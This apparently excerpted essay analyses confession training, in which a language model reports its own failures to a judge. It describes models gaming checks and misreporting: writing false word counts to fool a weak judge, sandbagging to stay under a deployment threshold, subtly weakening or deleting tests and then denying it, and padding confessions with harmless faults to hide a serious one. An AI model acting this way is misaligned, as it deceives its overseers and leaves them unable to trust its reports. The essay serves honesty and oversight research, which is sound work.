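In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so tricking them has the higher expected reward. If the model denies this in its confession, the denial might also trick the judge half the time. But an honest admission is easy to write, because the model can show how it tricked the tests, and easy to check, because the judge has to look at one thing instead of searching the whole answer for faults. If the judge accepts more than half of such admissions, honesty has the higher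 expected reward. In general, this happens when v > f, where v is the chance that the judge accepts an honest confession and f is the chance that it accepts the best dishonest one.

They tested this with a deliberately weak judge, which scored both the answers and the confessions. The tasks set an exact number of words for each sentence, such as alternating between 12 and 18. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence regardless of its length. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of the answers that broke the rule, but the confessions improved, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

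This supports the argument, but the researchers did not repeat the run without confession training, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the confession reward. The failure was also unusually easy to check, because once a confession points to a sentence, even a weak judge can check it by counting to 12.

### Vague confessions

Besides admitting or flatly denying a failure, an agent could write a vague confession in the style of Report D: "Retry handling may need further work." Suppose the judge accepts an honest admission of the three failures 95% of the time, a denial 50% of the time and this sentence 97% of the time, because nothing in the log contradicts it. The honest admission is then accepted more often than the denial but less often than the vague sentence. So f in the inequality has to be the acceptance rate of the evasion the judge accepts most often, which may be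 much higher than the rate for a lie.

The required structure lowers that rate. If the user asked the agent to run 40 tests and make them pass, the confession has to list this objective and say whether the work met it. Neither "may need further work" nor C's "I updated the retry logic" does that. The structure works like the list of required checks in the previous section, except that the agent writes the list itself. The agent could leave out the staging test, or state the objective as "improve retry handling" and mark it as met. The judge would then have to notice what is missing, which Fox and colleagues found to be hard for model judges even when they had the full source.

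Barak and colleagues provide some evidence that a newer, somewhat improved round of confession training reduced one form of hedging, at least in confessions. A separate judge sorted confessions by how directly they admitted a particular misbehaviour. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say that a specific objective had failed because of the behaviour, instead of saying it was unsure whether the behaviour had happened.

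The exception was a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly. The instructions stated that developers would not deploy the model if it scored above 50%. After training, the confessions on this test appeared to get worse. In most cases the judge counted as missed, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the limit. Logs seldom show that motive either.

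A fixed list of questions limits confessions in another way. Barak and colleagues point out that a model may answer the developers' questions honestly and still not reveal a problem the developers didn't know to ask about. The model's reasoning trace may expose such a problem, which is one reason Barak and colleagues want to use both confessions and reasoning traces.

### Failures the model doesn't know about

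OpenAI found that when a model failed to confess, it had usually misunderstood an ambiguous instruction or not noticed its own mistake. An agent can easily give a sincere but wrong confession in the same way, for example because it accepted a careless subagent's account of the files or tested an older version of the code than the one it delivered.

An outside developer ran into the same limit when repeating the word-count experiment with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. The confessions became more accurate over 100 training steps, but the developer scored them with a program that counted the words, a much better judge than OpenAI's. The model also didn't learn on its own to write false word counts, so the developer had to ask for counts in the instructions. In a separate test on models without confession training, asking them to number every word before confessing removed most of the wrong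 confessions. These models had not checked their work, rather than hiding a failure they knew about.

The trained model's honesty held up when it was warned that failed answers would count against its score, but fell sharply when it was instructed to claim full compliance regardless of the truth. An agent's developer would therefore have to control the instructions that accompany the request for a confession.

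An agent that can rerun the tests and open the delivered files while it writes the confession may find failures it had missed, including some that rereading its answer would not reveal. The confession reward would then encourage checking as well as candour. But it would also encourage the agent to delay its checks until after the main report, unless the developer rewards thorough work there too.

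### A biased judge differs from a noisy one

Critics object that the path-of-least-resistance argument treats the judge's mistakes as random. A model can't exploit random mistakes, but it can learn to admit every failure except those the judge always misses.

Suppose an agent weakened one of the retry tests so subtly that the judge would discover the change in only 1% of runs. If the agent explains what it did, the judge misunderstands the explanation in 5% of runs and marks the confession as inaccurate. The agent then gets full reward 99% of the time if it hides the change, but only 95% of the time if it admits it. While hiding the change, the agent could still mention a few harmless faults, such as a badly named variable, to make its confession look thorough.

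One remedy is a bonus that grows with the seriousness of the worst thing the agent truthfully admits. In this example, a bonus of 5% of the ordinary reward is enough for the agent to earn more by being honest. If the judge understood only 20% of the explanations, the bonus would have to be about four times the ordinary reward. A bonus that large would tempt the agent to exaggerate minor faults or confess to things it hadn't done.

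Defenders of confessions can reply that an agent rarely knows exactly what its judge will miss, and that an agent that often guesses wrong does better to admit everything. A developer can make guessing harder by giving the judge more computing time than the agent, or by varying the evidence the judge sees. This reply is strongest for obvious failures like the three failing tests, where a judge that reads the log has a good chance of noticing the omission. It weakens as agents get better at predicting judges and the agents' work becomes harder to check.

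*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a formal version of the objection. An honest agent reports what it believes, while a simulator reports what the evaluator would judge to be true. If the evaluator is right throughout training, both give the same answers and earn the same reward. They differ only later, on a question the evaluator would get wrong. No training method that relies on feedback about behaviour alone can therefore guarantee an honest agent, even if that feedback is perfect during training. The theorem doesn't show how often training produces a simulator, so confession training could still make most agents more honest, but a high score from the judge wouldn't show which kind of agent the developer had.

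### Better confessions or a more honest model

Researchers who have worked on similar training argue that a model learns little about honesty from being trained to tell the truth where it would have done so anyway. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before confession training, and the researchers found no deliberate omissions when they examined its mistakes at that stage. The training may therefore have taught the model to write more thorough confessions rather than to stop hiding things.

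The shift that Barak and colleagues measured, from "unsure" to a named failure, fits both explanations. A more thorough confession still helps a developer who wants to know about the three failing tests. But the shift gives little reason to expect that an agent with a strong incentive to conceal something would confess. To find out, researchers would have to run the experiment in a setting where the untrained model lies in its confessions.

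Evidence from related methods is mixed. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work by Li and colleagues, who trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions and found that the models also became more likely to admit to hidden objectives in adversarial tests. It also cites experiments at Anthropic in which honesty training in the ordinary chat format made models report on themselves more honestly. Adding a specially marked honest output worked no better than this general training. A separate output removes the conflict between rewards, but a model may not learn that different rules apply there.

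### Keeping the main model and its confessions apart

Confession training changes the same weights that the model uses for its normal work. *Split Personality Training* notes that this could in theory make the model worse at its tasks, even though confessions and tasks are rewarded separately. Its own method puts the honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the developer switches on only when asking for a self-report. The main model is unchanged when the adapter is off, which protects its skills but also means that training the adapter can't make the model's report to the user more honest.

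The separation also depends on what the developer does with the confessions. According to *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, they may lose their effectiveness if developers use them to train away bad behaviour. Suppose an agent deletes the three retry tests in 100 runs, admits it in 90 and denies it in ten. If the developer deducts reward from the 90, the ten denials earn more than the admissions. Training then favours agents that never delete tests, as the developer wants, but also agents that delete tests and deny it. The developer could instead repair the task, for example by running a protected copy of the tests that the agent can't edit. This removes the reward for deleting tests without penalizing the 90 admissions.
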